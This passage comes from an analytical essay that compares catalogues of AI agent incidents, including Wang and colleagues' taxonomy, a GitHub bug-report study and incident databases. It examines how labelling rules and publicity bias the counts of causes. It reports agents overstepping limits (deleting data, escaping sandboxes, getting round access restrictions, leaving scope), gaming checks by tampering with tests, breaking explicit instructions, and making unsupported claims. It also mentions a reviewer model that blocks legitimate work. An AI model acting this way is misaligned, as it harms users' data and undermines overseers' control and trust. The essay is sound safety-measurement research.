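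The count of 62 incidents out of 72 with no attacker also covers only published incidents. An owner will notice a deleted photo collection, whereas an attacker who makes an agent leak data has good reason to keep it secret. Attacks may therefore account for more than 10 in 72 incidents in real use. The count is at least robust to labelling errors. When Wang and colleagues had another model label the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it agreed in 66 cases about whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disagreements were incidents wrongly labelled as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have none.

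Causes are harder to label. The table gives the four labels that matter most here and the explanations that each could contain.

| Label | All 199 | 72 real-world harms | What the label could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 25 | 23 | Mostly prediction errors |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | 21 | A missing safeguard, with any kind of decision |
| Goal overreach | 27 | 10 | Misread objections, or objections given no weight |
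| Instruction disregard | 8 | 7 | Prediction errors, lost rules, or rules given no weight |
| Five other labels | 112 | 11 | Planted instructions, malicious components and rarer causes |

The five other labels are untrusted instruction (82 incidents), untrusted component (21), fabrication (6), failure escalation (2) and manipulation (1). Goal overreach covers agents that leave their scope, tamper with tests or escape a sandbox. Companies' evaluations supplied 21 of its 27 incidents. If one or two companies had kept those evaluations private, overreach would look like a minor problem.

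None of the labels corresponds to misread objection. An agent that knowingly deletes live pictures because it thinks the developer won't miss them might count as overreaching, or as having unchecked authority if the deletion was roughly what she had asked for. Wang and colleagues use the unchecked authority label for cases in which coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories. Those agents may not have realised that the repositories were public, or they may have known and assumed that nobody would mind. Readers therefore can't calculate the ratio of prediction errors to misread objections from the catalogue, even before anyone corrects it for publicity.

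The share of missing safeguards depends heavily on the rule that reserves "unchecked authority" for incidents that no other label fits. Under this rule, the label covers 21 of the 72 real-world harms, or 29%. If the rule were reversed, any incident without an adequate check would count as unchecked authority first. The share would then be 44 of 72, or 61%, if all 23 wrong-target incidents had also lacked such a check. If the incidents of overreach and disregard had lacked one too, it would be 61 of 72, or 85%. Nobody has recoded the incidents this way, so the last two figures are only illustrations. But they show that changing the rule could make missing safeguards look nearly universal instead of a minority problem, even if the facts stayed the same.

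The ranking is uncertain even with the rule fixed. The model that relabelled the 72 incidents chose the same root cause in 55 of them. "Wrong target" leads "unchecked authority" by only two incidents, so the 17 disagreements could easily reverse their order.

### Records that don't need an audience

A bug report can enter the record without interesting a journalist or going viral. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 reports from the GitHub pages of 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of the 789 selected. The agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint in 221 of the confirmed reports (40%), destroyed data or code in 134 (24%) and got round an access restriction in 100 (18%).

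The 40% is far above the 10% of real-world harms that Wang and colleagues attribute to instruction disregard. Part of the difference must come from how the cases were counted. Al Hasan and Biswas gave each report every label that applied, whereas Wang and colleagues would give only one label to an agent that wiped the wrong database during a code freeze. People who file bug reports may also stress the instructions they gave, to show that the tool was at fault. Or broken rules may actually be more common among mishaps too small for the news. The published counts don't separate these possibilities.

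Bug reports also have gaps. Users often leave out their prompts, so Al Hasan and Biswas don't try to infer what the user intended, and their label "deception" describes an unsupported claim in the agent's output rather than a motive. Without the prompt, a reader often can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or was never given it. The researchers also left out functional bugs that had no operational impact, so many mistakes that a check caught in time will also be missing here. They excluded six agent frameworks because most complaints about them concerned problems such as interface bugs and local setup errors. That makes sense for a study of models' failures, but it may hide cases where the surrounding program lost an instruction or skipped a check.

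Of the 16,586 reports, 547 (about 3%) described a confirmed safety failure. That percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail, because satisfied users don't file reports and one user may file several.

The taxonomy by Wang, Xiao and colleagues covers more incidents (695), but publicity still affects which ones it includes. They drew every incident from the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, whose entries rest on media reports. They acknowledge that such records may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, though they don't measure by how much. They also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total.

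They define an agent broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the 695 incidents (65%), a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, unlike in the deletions that make headlines. The most common failure, found in 261 incidents, is what they call boundary violation, in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Because this definition depends on what the user understood, not on what the agent expected, it would cover an agent that strayed into the wrong folder by mistake as well as one that misread an objection.

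Their list of what the two collections omit may be their most useful contribution to diagnosis. Neither collection has a field for how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether someone could have stopped it at some point, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without knowing whether someone could have stopped the agent, nobody can count missing safeguards from the entries. Adding such fields would make published incidents easier to diagnose, but unpublished incidents would still be missing.

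METR keeps a smaller list, *Documented AI agent incidents*, which according to Wang and colleagues scores 44 incidents for overreach and deception. Those scores could help someone study agents that exceeded their authority. They are less suited to counting causes, because an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may have neither overreached nor deceived anyone. With 44 incidents, a few additions could also change the balance considerably.

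### What a denominator would take

The makers of agents could compile a better record of causes than any catalogue, because their systems handle the harmless sessions as well as the harmful ones. None of them appears to have published a count of harmful sessions by cause alongside the total number of sessions. Anthropic did report a total when it tested its reviewing model on 10,000 ordinary actions, but that test measures how often the reviewer blocks legitimate work. OpenAI said, presumably based on internal reports, that Codex deleted files most often when users had given it full access without a sandbox. To judge how much the sandbox matters, readers would need to know what share of all sessions ran that way. If most did, most deletions would happen in those sessions even if the sandbox made no difference.

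A simple random sample of sessions would have to be very large. If a company read 3,000 of them and found no harm, it could say with 95% confidence only that harm occurs in fewer than about one session in 1,000. A service with a million sessions a day could still have nearly 1,000 harmful ones. A more efficient method would be to search all the logs for commands that delete, overwrite, publish or pay, and then read a random selection of the sessions that contain them. The selection should include commands that a check blocked or a user refused, because no public record contains those cases. The company would also need to record how many sessions it drew the selection from, so that it could convert the results into rates. This method would miss harm from commands that the search didn't cover, such as the costly cloud database, and the causes the company assigned would be only as reliable as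 the logs and any reruns it based them on.
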